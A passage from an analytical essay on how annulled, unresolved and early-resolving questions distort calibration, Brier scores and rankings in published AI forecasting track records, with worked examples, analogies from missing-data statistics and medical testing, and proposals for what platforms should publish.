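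The audit would probably be practical. The expert in the FutureSearch study needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question with AI help, and up to 55 minutes for the hardest. At the average speed, three raters who each judged the 60 excluded questions and 60 normal ones would need 78 hours in total. Broken questions would surely take longer, but probably not enough to make the audit impractical. Using AI agents as the only raters would be risky, because the Gemini agents readily resolved questions that they hadn't properly checked.

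Nobody appears to have published such an audit for AI questions. The closest published work is the check of 100 questions by Bosse and colleagues, which used a single expert and had no AI category. It measured how often questions needed annulment and whether an automated system resolved them correctly, but it didn't give the annulled questions shadow resolutions or compare them with forecasts.

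## How leaving questions out changes calibration and accuracy scores

Even without such an audit, simple arithmetic shows how much a track record would change if platforms annulled more AI questions heading for Yes than for No, or the reverse.

Let *p* be the chance that an event happens. Let *a*₁ be the chance that the platform annuls the question if the event happens, and *a*₀ the chance that it annuls the question if the event doesn't. Of many such questions, a share *p*(1 − *a*₁) will resolve Yes and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*₀) will resolve No. The Yes rate among scored questions is therefore

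*p*(1 − *a*₁) / [*p*(1 − *a*₁) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*₀)]

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster says 75% on each of 1,000 questions, and 750 of the events happen. If the platform annuls 10% of the questions whose events happened (75) and 2% of the rest (5), that leaves 675 Yes and 245 No resolutions, for a Yes rate of 73%. The table compares this case with three others. All the annulment rates are hypothetical.

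| Annulled if the event happens | Annulled if it doesn't | Annulled overall | Yes rate among scored questions | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 8% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 10% | 2% | 8% | 73% | 0.196 |
| 40% | 5% | 31% | 65% | 0.235 |
| 5% | 40% | 14% | 83% | 0.149 |

The second row has the same overall annulment rate as the estimate for Metaculus, and the scores are only slightly distorted. In the third row, a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks clearly overconfident and scores only a little better than someone who always says 50%. No known platform annuls 31% of its questions, but a narrow group of questions, such as those tied to one benchmark, might lose that large a share. In the last row, the same forecaster looks too cautious and gets a Brier score that overstates their accuracy.

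The formula is simpler in terms of odds. A 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1, and annulment multiplies these odds by (1 − *a*₁)/(1 − *a*₀). In the second row, this ratio is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, which gives odds of about 2.76 to 1. The bias depends only on this ratio, so a platform could annul 90% of its questions without biasing the rest if it annulled the same share of events and non-events.

The odds stay the same only if *a*₁ equals *a*₀. This is a precise version of a rule dreev suggested in the comments on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, that the chance of an N/A should be "consistent across all universes that the market is predicting among". Dreev was unsure of the wording. The creator who rigs a market on aliens breaks this rule as badly as possible, because every such market that isn't voided resolves Yes, however unlikely aliens are.

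A calibration chart is unlikely to reveal a mild violation. It would take about 2,800 questions forecast at 75% for the 1.6-point gap in the second row to reach two standard errors, but only about 80 for the gap in the third row.

### When the average score hides the problem

Annulment changes the expected Brier score by the gap between *p* and the scored Yes rate, multiplied by 2*f* − 1, where *f* is the forecast. Annulling mostly Yes questions therefore worsens the score of a 75% forecast by half the gap, doesn't change the score of a 50% forecast, and makes forecasters who gave probabilities below 50% look better.

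These effects can cancel. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 75% on 400 questions and 25% on another 400, and the platform annuls 40% of events and 5% of non-events:

| Forecast | Events that happened | Scored Yes | Scored No | Yes rate among scored questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 300 of 400 | 180 | 95 | 65% | 0.235 |
| 25% | 100 of 400 | 60 | 285 | 17% | 0.149 |

The average Brier score on the 620 scored questions is 0.1875, exactly what it would have been on all 800. Yet annulment has made both rows of the calibration table wrong by more than seven points, which someone who saw only the average would miss. The effects on the two groups cancel exactly only because the groups started out equal in size.

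Conversely, annulments can change the average score while leaving calibration intact. Suppose a calibrated forecaster answers 100 questions at 50% and 100 at 90%, with expected Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.09, for an average of 0.17. If the platform annuls 40 of the 50% questions at random, the expected average improves to 0.15 because fewer hard questions count, even though the forecaster is no better than before.

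*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains why the mix of questions affects scores so much. A forecaster who knows only that a type of event happens with frequency *b*, and always forecasts *b*, has an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 for coin tosses but 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. A benchmark can therefore become easier just by losing its most uncertain questions.

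### Forecasting the chance of a scored Yes

So far the forecaster has reported 75% regardless of the annulment rule. Someone who knows the rule can do better. An annulled question costs nothing, so the expected penalty for reporting *f* is

*p*(1 − *a*₁)(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*₀)*f*²

This is smallest when *f* equals the Yes rate among scored questions. The forecaster therefore does best to report the chance of Yes given that the question is scored, which is 65% if the platform annuls 40% of events and 5% of non-events. If the platform annuls every non-event, the best report is 100%, so it makes sense to forecast 99% on a question that can only end as Yes or annulled.

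*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general result. Suppose you multiply each score from a proper scoring rule, one that rewards honest reports, by a weight that depends on the outcome. A forecaster then does best by reporting their true probabilities multiplied by the same weights and rescaled to add up to one. Weights of 1 − *a*₁ for Yes and 1 − *a*₀ for No give the annulment formula.

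The reward for adjusting a forecast is the squared gap between the two probabilities. It is about 0.009 per scored question when the probabilities are 75% and 65%, but less than 0.0003 when they are 75% and 73%. Few people would bother to estimate annulment rates for the smaller reward, so the incentive is probably a serious problem only for questions with an obvious flaw.

Where leaving questions out does matter, it makes the track record misleading. For example, two forecasters may both believe that each event in a set has a 75% chance, but only 65% of the questions that are scored resolve Yes. The forecaster who reports 75% will look overconfident and the one who reports 65% will look perfectly calibrated, even though somebody deciding whether to prepare for one of the events needs the 75% figure.

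A 65% forecast correctly answers a different question, which is how likely the event is if the question isn't annulled. It is like a bet on a horse that is void if the horse doesn't run, except that bettors know about that condition and readers of an AI forecast usually don't. If every forecaster adjusted in the same way and readers knew both annulment rates, readers could work back to the 75%. But a crowd forecast probably mixes people who adjust with people who don't, and then readers can't recover it.

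The same thing can happen to a market price. In dreev's headset example, an N/A is more likely if the headset is bad, because traders will predict this and the buyer will stay away. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the buyer would like the headset, and the market resolves N/A 20% of the time if they would and 80% of the time if they wouldn't. Among markets that resolve Yes or No, the Yes rate is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. A trader who only cares about profit should treat 31% as the fair price, about three times the chance that the buyer would like the headset.

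Forcing an answer on every broken question also distorts calibration, because some of the answers will be wrong. If a platform gets 5% of its resolutions backwards, whether or not the event happened, a calibrated 75% forecast will resolve Yes 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5% of the time. This distortion is slightly larger than the one caused by annulling 10% of events and 2% of non-events.

Paleka and colleagues studied such errors under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. In their model, true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share *η* of resolutions is wrong. A forecaster who never goes below 2*η*/(1 + 2*η*) or above 1 − 2*η*/(1 + 2*η*) will score better than one who always reports the true probability. With 5% errors, the best limits are about 9% and 91%. Wrong resolutions therefore push forecasts away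 from 0 and 1, whereas annulment can push them toward one of those extremes.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians have studied this problem for decades, mostly in surveys and medical trials. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when analysts can safely ignore the process that makes data go missing. One condition is that the data are "missing at random". *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) explains that this means the chance of the observed gaps doesn't depend on the missing values, given the values you can see.

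The term is confusing, because it doesn't mean that every value is equally likely to go missing. Statisticians call that stricter condition "missing completely at random", a phrase that doesn't appear in Rubin's paper. When neither condition holds, the data are "missing not at random". *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates the three types with a weighing scale, and each has a counterpart among annulled questions:

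| Type | Weighing scale | Forecasting platform |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The batteries run out | Every question has the same chance of annulment |
| Missing at random | The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and somebody recorded the surface | Annulment depends on recorded facts such as the forecast or topic, but not otherwise on the outcome |
| Missing not at random | The scale fails more often for heavy objects | Annulment is more likely if the event happened, even among similar questions |

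The annulled questions among the 200 at 50% and 90% were missing at random. The platform annulled more of the 50% questions, but within each group, a question's outcome didn't affect whether it was annulled. An analyst can correct a record like this by giving more weight to the remaining questions in the group that lost more. Counting each of the 60 remaining 50% questions as 100/60 of a question brings the expected score back to 0.17.

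Whether data are missing at random can depend on what the analyst recorded. Suppose a platform has 200 questions, half about AI and half about politics, all with forecasts of 75%. If 90 of the AI events and 60 of the political events happen, the forecasts look perfectly calibrated overall. The platform then annuls 30 of the AI questions at random, which removes 27 Yes outcomes and 3 No outcomes. The Yes rate falls to 123 out of 170, or 72%.

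The platform annulled more AI questions than political ones, but it treated AI events and non-events alike. When the topics are combined, the platform appears to have annulled 18% of events and only 6% of non-events, which might lead an analyst to suspect bias against Yes. Splitting the record by topic removes the apparent bias and shows that the forecaster was too cautious about AI.

If annulment still depends on the outcome after such adjustments, reweighting the scored questions won't fix the problem. An analyst can't tell from the scored questions whether it does, because that would require the missing outcomes. The analyst has to find out more about why questions were annulled or test how much the results change under different assumptions.

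Seaman and colleagues also describe a disagreement between two statisticians that bears on how to judge a platform. Heitjan gave an example in which a measurement could have been missing for some people but happened to be available for everyone, and he called the data missing at random. Diggle disagreed because the chance of a value going missing still depended on the value itself. Heitjan's definition considered only the gaps that occurred, while Diggle's covered every gap that could have occurred.

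Both definitions are useful for forecasting. If a tournament promises to annul any near-success by an AI system and none occurs, its record has no gaps to correct for. But forecasters who knew about the promise had a reason to adjust their forecasts, and those forecasts are in the record.

Some outcome-dependent gaps are easy to avoid by scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed. A question about whether something will happen before 2036 can often resolve early if it happens, but has to stay open until the deadline if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gave 30% on each of 200 questions. The deadlines have passed for 100 of them, and 30 of those events happened. The other 100 have later deadlines, and ten of those events have already happened. Counting every resolved question gives 40 Yes out of 110, or 36%, which makes a calibrated forecaster's probabilities look too low.

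Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one AI forecasting benchmark had resolved early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by the evaluation date. In the example, this rule would exclude the ten early Yes resolutions and restore the rate to 30%.

### A parallel from medical testing

Doctors face a similar problem when they evaluate a scan for cancer, because a biopsy is the only way to be sure who has the disease, and they mostly biopsy people whose scans look abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

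| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and correctly cleared 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%. But the study biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans. If the rest had cancer at the same rate, the scan missed about 50 cancers instead of five. Correcting for this distortion, called verification bias, lowers the sensitivity to 57% and raises the specificity to 91%.

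The correction leaves one figure unchanged, the roughly 67% of biopsied patients with abnormal scans who had cancer. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain that such predictive values stay unbiased if the decision to check a patient depends only on the test result. A predictive value is much like a row in a calibration table, since both give the share of cases with a given result that turned out positive.

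Outcome-dependent annulment is the reverse case, because it depends on the outcome (the disease) rather than the forecast (the scan). In the example with 800 questions, 300 of the 400 events that happened had forecasts of 75%. After annulment, 240 of those events were still scored, and 180 of them had forecasts of 75%. The share is 75% both times, so the record still correctly shows how often forecasters gave 75% to events that happened, though it no longer shows how likely an event is when they forecast 75%.

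An annulled question may be even more like an unclear medical test result. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, warn that researchers who drop unclear results can overestimate a test's accuracy, because some of the patients with these results are between healthy and ill and are the hardest to classify. AI questions annulled because a model's score is close to the threshold may likewise be among the hardest to forecast.

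The medical example also shows that a correction can depend heavily on a few cases. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the biopsies had found two cancers among patients with normal scans, and 87% if they had found one. A single patient out of 500 changes the result by ten points because the correction counts each such patient as ten. A researcher who gave shadow resolutions to only a few excluded questions and scaled them up to represent the rest would have the same problem.

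### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can calculate the record under the most extreme possibilities for the missing outcomes, without guessing why they are missing. Manski's *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988) applies this method to a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. Researchers had interviewed 106 homeless men and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 had homes.

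Of the 64 men who were located, 21 had homes, or 33%. Applying that rate to all 106 men assumes that the 42 missing men were like the others, but men who had found homes may have been harder to locate. If none of the missing men had a home, the true rate was 21 out of 106, or 20%. If all of them did, it was 63 out of 106, or 59%. The width of this range always equals the missing share, here about 40 percentage points.

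The same method works for a calibration table. Suppose a forecaster said 75% on 100 questions, of which 69 resolved Yes, 23 resolved No and eight were annulled. The published Yes rate is 69 out of 92, exactly 75%. Counting all eight as No would lower it to 69%, and counting them all as Yes would raise it to 77%.

The range for the Brier score also depends on the forecasts. Each annulled question would add 0.0625 to the total if it resolved Yes and 0.5625 if it resolved No, so the average over all 100 questions is between 0.178 and 0.218, compared with the published 0.188. If the eight annulled questions had forecasts of 50%, each would add 0.25 either way, and the range would shrink to a single value. The range is widest when the forecasts on the annulled questions are very confident.

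The answer must lie within these bounds, but the extremes are usually implausible. An analyst can narrow the bounds by assuming, for example, that neither outcome made annulment more than twice as likely as the other did. Under that assumption, either five or six of the eight events happened, and the Yes rate on all 100 questions is 74% or 75%. The narrower range is reliable only if the assumption holds, and the analyst can't confirm that from the scored questions.

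Bounds are much less informative for comparisons between groups, because the uncertainty about both groups adds up. Manski's range for homeless women was 10% to 65%, because researchers found only 14 of the 31. The men's rate could be anywhere from 45 percentage points lower than the women's to 50 points higher. The same problem arises when comparing AI forecasts with forecasts on other topics, or an AI system with people who answered different questions.

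### How exclusions change rankings

Leaving out cases because of their outcomes can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. For example, someone who always predicts disaster will look accurate if forecasts are checked only after disasters. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases and compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist", who had the same information but always added 2.5 to the prediction. On all the cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). On only the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller (1.61 against 2.12).

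When outcomes were highly predictable, the ideal forecaster stayed ahead even on the extreme cases. Rankings are therefore most easily distorted when outcomes are hard for anyone to predict, as AI milestones years away often are.

Annulment is a much milder kind of selection, but it can still change a close ranking. Suppose Ana and a second forecaster, Ben, answer the same 100 questions. On 60 of them they give identical forecasts and average 0.12. On the other 40, which are about AI milestones, Ana always says 60% and Ben always says 40%. Of these 40 events, 22 happen. The platform annuls eight of the AI questions, seven of whose events happened:

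| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Average on all 100 questions | 0.172 | 0.180 |
| Published average on 92 questions | 0.171 | 0.167 |

Ana's average barely changes, but Ben overtakes her. Ben underestimated AI progress, and the annulments removed seven of the questions that would have shown it. If the platform had instead chosen eight of the 40 AI questions at random, Ben would have overtaken Ana about 4% of the time and tied with her another 15% of the time.

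Rankings can also change when annulment doesn't depend on the outcome. Paleka and colleagues describe a benchmark with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events. One forecaster is perfect on the rare events but has no insight into the coin tosses, and gets an average score of 0.125 (lower is better). The other has no insight into the rare events but averages 0.15 on the coin tosses, and wins with about 0.10 overall. If administrators annulled 27 of the coin-toss questions at random, the first forecaster would narrowly win.

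An analyst can check a ranking without knowing how every excluded question should have resolved. Ana and Ben forecast the same eight annulled questions, so any outcome would have applied to both. Each Yes would have improved Ana's total by 0.20 relative to Ben's, and each No would have done the reverse. Ben leads by 0.40 on the published questions, so Ana should rank first if at least six of the eight events happened.

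The omitted questions can change whether Ana or Ben ranks higher only if the two gave different forecasts on them. If their forecasts had been identical on all eight, Ben would have stayed ahead whatever the outcomes, and nobody would need to investigate those outcomes to decide who did better.

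## How much published AI track records depend on excluded questions

Most published records of AI forecasts include the number of scored questions but little information about the rest. A question can be missing from the score because the platform annulled it, its deadline hasn't passed, or nobody resolved it after the deadline. In the early records, annulment probably accounted for the fewest missing questions.

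### Late and unfinished questions

A July 2021 review covered 259 Metaculus questions about AI, 41 of which asked when something would happen. Seven of the 41 had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. Questions about events that hadn't happened yet were still open, so the resolved ones were skewed towards early events and don't show that AI was moving faster than forecasters thought.

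To get around this, the review took all 41 questions and checked how likely the crowd had thought each event was to happen by then:

| Crowd's chance that the event would have happened by July 2021 | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

The top row is hard to interpret, since "under 25%" could mean 1% or 24%. On the other 11 questions, the crowd expected between 5.75 and 8.5 events, depending on where in each range its forecasts fell. Four happened, or five if you count one that Metaculus arguably should have resolved already. So the crowd had, if anything, expected slightly too much of AI. Counting only resolved questions had suggested the opposite, and annulment did not cause the difference.

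The review also examined 41 Yes-or-No questions about whether some AI development would happen by a deadline. Half of these ran for 77 days or less, so early resolution matters much less here. The crowd's forecasts implied about 17.5 Yes resolutions, and there were 11. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would resolve Yes about 2.5% of the time. The outcomes of AI questions are often correlated, which makes the shortfall less surprising than that. Open Philanthropy (2023) later called the review's evidence weak and inconclusive.

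It is weaker still because overdue questions that hadn't been resolved were missing. Somebody who had written many of Metaculus' AI questions told the reviewer that they planned to resolve up to 40 of these within weeks, but they still hadn't done so eighteen months later.

Suppose all 40 overdue questions were Yes-or-No questions with the same average forecast, about 43%, as the 41 that resolved. Some were probably of other types, so this overstates the gap. The crowd would then have expected about 34.5 Yes resolutions from the 81 questions. If 24 of the overdue questions had resolved Yes, there would have been no shortfall. The Yes rate on all 81 could be from 14% to 63%, compared with 27% on the questions that resolved.

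The overdue questions would probably have resolved No more often than Yes, because a Yes usually comes with an announcement that somebody posts on the question page, while a No requires an administrator to check that nothing happened. If so, resolving them would have strengthened the finding that forecasters expected too much.

Prieto's analysis for Open Philanthropy has a larger gap because it doesn't separate annulled questions from pending ones. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Many of the other 42 must still have been open, since the questions looked between six months and more than six years ahead. If Metaculus' estimated 8% annulment rate applied to the finished questions, about 6 of 75 would have been annulled, leaving about 36 pending.

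The split between annulled and pending questions matters because the pending ones will eventually be scored. About 48 of the 69 scored forecasts (70%) did better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. If only the six annulled questions are treated as unknown, the share for all 75 finished questions is between 64% and 72%. Treating all 42 unscored questions as unknown widens the range to 43–81%.

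These questions mostly asked for a figure on a given date, such as the best score on a benchmark, so a breakthrough didn't make them resolve early. But the pending questions covered later years, while most of the scored ones had deadlines before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The analysis found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. That finding applies to forecasts for the years up to early 2023, and the roughly 36 pending questions would have tested whether the pattern continued.

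The early-resolution problem also affects a current leaderboard. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes a leaderboard that runs major AI models on most open Metaculus questions and scores them as the questions resolve. Long-range questions that resolve early mostly resolve Yes, so a model that gives such events high probabilities may look better now than it will in ten years. Metaculus' seasonal tournaments largely avoid this problem because their questions all resolve within a few months.

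### What six missing questions could do to a score

In 2023, forecasters argued about whether Metaculus' AI forecasts were better than chance. In one analysis, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of the questions. On all 64 binary AI questions that had resolved, the score was 0.207. A second aggregate, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records, scored 0.182.

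Metaculus gave no count of the AI questions it had resolved Ambiguous, the label it then used for annulled questions as well. At an 8% rate, 64 scored questions would imply about six missing ones. Here is what those six could do to the score of 0.207, depending on the crowd's forecast:

| Forecast on the six missing questions | Score if all six were Yes | Score if all six were No |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.211 | 0.211 |
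| 60% | 0.203 | 0.220 |
| 75% | 0.195 | 0.237 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.259 |

This assumes that the 8% rate for Metaculus as a whole applies to binary AI questions, that the crowd gave the same forecast on all six questions, and that its forecast didn't change while they were open. The last assumption matters because Metaculus averaged scores over each question's lifetime.

If the six forecasts were each 75%, the worst-case score would be 0.237, which happens to match the critic's figure. It would occur only if none of the six events happened, and the chance of that is about 1 in 4,000 if the forecasts were calibrated and the questions unrelated. If Metaculus had excluded the six questions at random, the expected score on all 70 would be 0.205, almost the same as the published figure.

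Luck alone could have moved the score by a similar amount. If a calibrated forecaster says 75% on 64 unrelated questions, the standard error of their score is about 0.027. The 75% range around the published score of 0.207 extends 0.012 below it and 0.030 above it. In Metaculus' simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

The analyst's choices matter as much. Switching from the critic's subset to all 64 questions improved the score by 0.030, and switching from the Community Prediction to the weighted aggregate improved it by another 0.025. When forecasts are scored also matters. For questions on all topics that resolved by March 2023, the Community Prediction scored about 0.126 averaged over each question's lifetime but 0.092 at resolution, when the answer was often nearly obvious.

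The six questions could matter more than these choices only if the forecasts on them were confident and mostly missed in the same direction. That could happen if administrators annulled questions mainly when the result surprised people.

The bounds are much wider for questions with numerical answers. Metaculus scored 88 of these with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as whether the figure will be below 10 or below 11. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly. An 8% annulment rate would mean about eight missing questions, each of which could score anything from 0 to 1. The score on all 96 could therefore be anywhere from 0.088 to 0.171.

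The high figure, which would nearly erase the crowd's advantage, assumes that on all eight questions the crowd was certain the answer would be at one end of the range and the answer was at the other. Anyone who could see the eight forecasts could probably rule this out in a few minutes.

### One missing question in 33

The 2025 Astral Codex Ten contest is easier to check. The crowd scored 0.17 on the 32 binary questions counted by Entropic Thoughts, and the annulled Starbucks question, with a crowd forecast of about 75%, seems to be the only one missing. Adding it gives:

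- If Yes: (32 × 0.17 + 0.0625) / 33 ≈ 0.167
- If No: (32 × 0.17 + 0.5625) / 33 ≈ 0.182

This assumes that 0.17 is a simple average across questions and that the crowd would have stayed at 75% until the contest took its final forecasts two days later. The published score is also rounded. If the unrounded score was anywhere from 0.165 to 0.175, the full range is 0.162 to 0.187. Publishing two more decimal places would have narrowed that range almost as much as knowing how the Starbucks question should have resolved.

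The missing question can't change how Entropic Thoughts ranks against the crowd. The blogger scored 0.21, which over 32 questions is at least 0.96 points worse in total than the crowd, allowing for rounding. The crowd could have lost at most about 0.56 points on the Starbucks question, so the blogger would still have scored worse even with a perfect forecast there.

But the contest also covered US politics and international events, according to Astral Codex Ten. Anyone measuring how well the crowd predicted AI would use only a few of the 33 questions. Suppose five of the scored questions were about AI and the crowd averaged 0.17 on those as well. Adding the Starbucks question would then bring the average to between 0.152 and 0.235. The annulment hardly affects the contest's overall record, but it could make the difference between its AI forecasts looking good and looking close to useless.

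### Close contests between people and AI systems

Metaculus also runs tournaments in which a team of ten AI bots competes against ten Pro forecasters, whom it selects for their strong track records. It compares the teams with a head-to-head score. For a question that resolves Yes, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), so the bots lose about 29 points if their forecast is 60% and the Pros' is 80%.

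In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the Pros by an average of 20.03 points per question on 93 questions. Metaculus had asked the Pros 100 questions but annulled four and couldn't match three others to the bots' versions. To erase the Pros' lead, the bots would have had to beat them by an average of 266 points on those seven questions, which means assigning the actual outcomes about 14 times as much probability as the Pros did. The Pros' win was therefore safe however the seven questions turned out.

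By spring 2026, the bots had almost caught up with the Pros. Metaculus reported an average score of −1.25 for the bots on 99 questions, which put them about 124 points behind in total. It excluded one more question because an ambiguity prevented a clear resolution. If that question had counted, and the bots had given 70% to the outcome while the Pros gave it 20%, the bots would have gained 125 points and finished narrowly ahead.

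*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller lead for the summer, 0.26 points per question. If there were again about 100 questions, the total gap was around 26 points. An ordinary disagreement on a single question could close it, for example if the bots had given the outcome 39% and the Pros 30%.

Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant, so the sensible conclusion is that the teams were about equal, regardless of which came first. Swapping their order would still change a headline saying that the Pros beat the bots.

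The spring tournament also has the most informative published count of annulments. Of 327 questions, 30 didn't count, or 9%, close to the 8% estimated for Metaculus overall. But the losses were very uneven:

| | Asked | Left out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions for bots only | 227 | 29 | 13% |
| Questions also given to Pros | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Metaculus chose the Pros' questions at random from each week's upcoming bot questions, with some scheduling constraints. If annulments were unrelated to who was forecasting, about nine of the 30 annulled questions should have been among the Pros' questions. The chance of at most one being there would be less than 1 in 5,000.

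The difference probably comes from how Metaculus handled the Pros' questions. Pros had three days to forecast, compared with an hour and a half for bots, and could discuss each question in the comments, so they may have spotted flaws in time for somebody to fix them. Administrators may also have worked harder to find an answer when they needed one to compare bots with people, or replaced flawed questions before they reached the Pros.

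Either way, the annulment rate seems to depend heavily on how much care a question gets. That is encouraging for platforms that want to annul fewer questions. It also means that the 8% rate used in the calculation for the 64 questions may not apply to a particular group of AI questions.

The 29 missing questions could also have affected which bots faced the Pros, because Metaculus used the bot-only questions to choose the team of ten. Metaculus found that weighting the bot-only questions differently would have produced the same team. A similar check could try different answers to the annulled questions to see whether any bots near tenth place would drop out.

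### How ForecastBench handles missing answers

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, relies less on hand-written questions. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as economic figures and armed conflicts (Metaculus, 2026).

The market questions in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) can have the same problems as other forecasting questions. The benchmark scores each forecast on these questions against the platform's crowd forecast from the day before until the platform resolves the question, and then against the actual outcome. The main text gives no rule for questions that the platform annuls, which never get an outcome, and no count of them.

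The rule for scoring annulled questions would affect a model's track record. Suppose the crowd forecast was 75% when a platform annulled a question. If the benchmark kept using 75% as the answer, a model that had also forecast 75% would get a perfect score on a question that was never resolved. If the benchmark dropped the question, the model would get no score for it. Using the crowd forecast as the answer favors models that copy the crowd, which is easy when they can see its forecast.

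Karger and colleagues have a clear rule for missing forecasts, and a rule for missing outcomes could be just as short. A model that skips a market question receives the crowd's forecast from the day forecasts were due, and one that skips a database question receives 50%. They acknowledge that some people may find the rule for market questions too generous.

Excluding a market question can also have a disproportionate effect on the overall score. The score weights the two halves of the benchmark equally, but the first comparison with people had 76 market forecasts and 422 database forecasts, so each market question counted as much as five or six database forecasts.

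This mattered little when the paper came out, because expert forecasters led the best AI model by 0.096 to 0.122. By July 2026, however, the institute thought AI agents had probably caught up with skilled forecasters on the benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). With the gap that small, an unpublished rule about annulled questions could affect who appears to be ahead. It would also affect sites that republish the results, such as Epoch AI, which takes its figures from the public leaderboard.

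### Benchmarks that rarely annul

Questions generated from databases seldom have unclear wording. For example, it is easy to check whether a country had at least 10% more protests this month than last if the database has both figures. ForecastBench also updates these resolutions when the data are revised, so early errors don't stay in the record. A low annulment rate for this type of question is a sign that the questions are good. However, it is hard to write questions about new AI capabilities this way.

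A benchmark can also have a low annulment rate because its resolver answers questions it should have annulled. In a sample of 100 questions from the FutureSearch study, the automated system annulled one of the three that the expert would have annulled. If that sample is typical, the system wrongly resolved about 30 of the 1,499 questions as Yes or No instead of annulling them.

Readers can count annulled questions, but they can't distinguish a question with an unfounded answer from any other. Its effect on the scores depends on how the resolver guesses. Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 30% on 100 questions, eight of which are broken, and the resolver answers No whenever it finds no evidence of a Yes. The expected Yes rate falls from 30% to 27.6%, and the forecaster's Brier score improves from 0.210 to 0.200. Anyone who gives low probabilities benefits in this way, even though their forecasts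 are no better.

A resolver can also err toward Yes. A Gemini agent like those used by Bosse and colleagues, which tended to accept search results as true, might find a headline about a 93% score on CodeTest and answer Yes. That answer matches the question's intent, but only because the agent did not apply the rules, and it would also have answered Yes based on a company's exaggerated press release.

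These errors were probably too rare to change the study's main results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149, a total difference of 1.5 over 100 questions. Two unfounded answers in every 100 could account for that difference only if each favored Gemini by an average of 0.75, which would require the two models to make very different forecasts. The smallest improvement the study highlights, from 0.141 to 0.132 when a model first broke questions into parts, would require an average effect of 0.45 per unfounded answer.

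It would be more worrying if the resolver and a forecaster made the same mistakes. Three of the resolving agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which was also the best forecaster. If Gemini misreads a rule the same way when it forecasts and when it resolves the question, it gets credit for the error. There is no evidence that this happened, but a benchmark could reduce the risk by using a different company's model to resolve questions.

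Bosse and colleagues also removed most flawed questions before anyone forecast on them. Their system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after checking for ambiguity and other problems. Filtering at this stage can make a benchmark easier or harder, but it can't remove bad forecasts from a track record, because no one has forecast yet. Even after this filtering, outside forecasters who rated 149 questions judged 12 of them ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A platform could drop such questions before they open instead of waiting to see whether the flaw matters.

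### What a record should publish

Readers can currently learn very different amounts about the questions that don't count:

| Record | Scored | Left out | Published detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AI questions to 2023 | 64 binary, 88 numerical | No count | None |
| Open Philanthropy, AI tournament to 2023 | 69 | 42 | Annulled and pending questions combined |
| Metaculus, bots against Pros, second quarter of 2025 | 93 | 7 | 4 annulled, 3 unmatched |
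| Metaculus, bot tournament, spring 2026 | 297 | 30 | Total, with the Pros' share |
| Bosse and colleagues, AI-written questions | 1,494 | 5 | Total, with a human check of 100 |

The most useful addition to a track record would be the number of questions asked, scored, annulled, ambiguous, pending and overdue, with separate figures for AI questions if the record reports a separate AI score. Conditional questions whose condition wasn't met should be counted separately.

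Each annulled question should also have the date of annulment and a short reason, such as "source closed" or "event had already happened". With the date, readers can tell whether the platform annulled the question before or after the result was known. The reason would let them see whether annulments cluster around AI successes, which they can't judge for the Starbucks question.

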